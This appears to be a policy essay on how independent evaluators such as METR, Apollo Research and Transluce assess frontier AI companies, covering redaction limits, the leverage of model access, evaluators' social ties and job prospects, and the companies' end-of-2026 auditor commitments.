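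Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it also supplied equipment and office space. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's program appeared much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

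| Arrangement | Length | Limits on publication | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto a report | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | How redactions affected its conclusions |
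| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The same kind of redactions, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |

These limits can keep important findings from the public even if the evaluator has no conflict of interest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help its rivals, which is plausible for much of it because the assessment was about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement because they can't see most of what it relied on.

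Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. One likely reason for the difference is that METR later had much deeper access, and companies will want to redact more when an evaluator sees more of their commercial secrets.

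Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an OpenAI engineer told Apollo's evaluators that her team had skipped a safety test. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company delay or block the kind of information that insiders are most useful for. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

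Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the limits of an assessment, such as a company withholding the main evidence. Readers who know about these limits can treat a reassuring conclusion with more caution. But they have to notice the warning, and a headline announcing that a model has passed an outside assessment will probably reach many more people.

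Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These models may be more capable than the ones on sale and have weaker safeguards, so the restriction could hide some of the most serious findings. The safety committee will see those findings, so it matters that the committee is willing to act on them.

### Access as a reward

An AI company can pressure an evaluator it doesn't pay. Donors can replace lost funding, but only the company can give an evaluator access to its models and records. An organization that has built its reputation on that access could lose much of its influence if the company withdrew it.

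*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it, whereas a bank can't send away a government examiner who writes a critical report.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which an evaluator afraid of losing access might have left out.

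Neither side had much to lose from the disagreement, however, because METR still thought the overall risk was low. METR's independence would face a harder test if it concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a model earning billions of dollars. Anthropic would have an obvious reason to end the arrangement, and METR might be tempted to soften its language to stay and influence the next decision.

A contract could reduce this temptation by guaranteeing access for two years and letting the company end it early only for a serious breach, such as a leak of secrets. If the company ended it for any other reason, the evaluator could say so publicly. Having several evaluators would also help, because if a company removed one after a critical report, the others would still be evaluating it.

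Independence also depends on how much the company controls what is evaluated. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria, rather than just confirm that a company passed tests it picked itself. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities, but only within one very large training run, so it could miss a problem elsewhere.

### Friends and future jobs

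METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks that if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as accountants, METR would probably have to stop assessing the company. An accountant who had dated or lived with someone she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

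Few people know enough about advanced AI to evaluate it, and many of them have worked or studied together. Barring evaluators from assessing any friend's work would exclude much of the available talent, but a narrower rule could cover only partners, housemates and recent colleagues. Evaluators from different fields are less likely to share friends and blind spots. Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

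Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If METR recorded its tests in enough detail, someone outside its social circle could rerun a sample of them. This would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat, though the second evaluator would need access to the same model.

The prospect of a job at an AI company can bias an evaluator more than owning shares does. Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of eventually getting such a job, which would pay her $2 million more than she would otherwise earn. If a blunt report would cut that chance to 10%, it would cost her $200,000 on average, compared with $120,000 for the in-house evaluator in the earlier example.

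A one-year cooling-off period would reduce the evaluator's temptation but not remove it, since she could wait a year and still collect most of the money. A longer period would work better but make evaluation a less attractive career. It could also weaken her incentive to impress employers with accurate work, an incentive that improved ratings by analysts at Moody's. OpenAI has at least recognized the problem, since *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its rules for the four assessors.

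People who leave AI companies for evaluation groups need rules too. An engineer who leaves Anthropic for one may still own millions of dollars in Anthropic stock. She would have to sell it to meet Anthropic's own definition of an independent evaluator. Even without the stock, she might be reluctant to find fault with a system she helped build.

### The auditor deadline of 31 December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised the US government that they will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the same date. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review whether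 they have complied.

The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and publish nothing for a year. The commitments also provide no outside funding, so each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

Anthropic and OpenAI may not need to change much. OpenAI has presented its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments to the White House, and Anthropic mentioned the same commitments when it announced METR's access. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI began in early December, so its pilot will still be running at the deadline. The other four companies have had less than a month since the White House announced the dates, and they may be tempted to hire whichever available assessor asks for the least access.

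The companies could fix the payment problem cheaply by, for example, paying $200 million a year into a shared fund, which an outside body would use to assign qualified auditors and pay them fixed fees. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone earns that much revenue in just over a day. US accounting already works partly like this, because listed companies pay a levy that funds the regulator of audit firms.

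The fund would have to collect contributions even from a company that disliked its last audit. It would also need a large enough pool of auditors to choose from, which may take years to develop. The fund couldn't make a company open its records, so the auditors would need a binding contract or a law that gave them access regardless of what they had written the year before.
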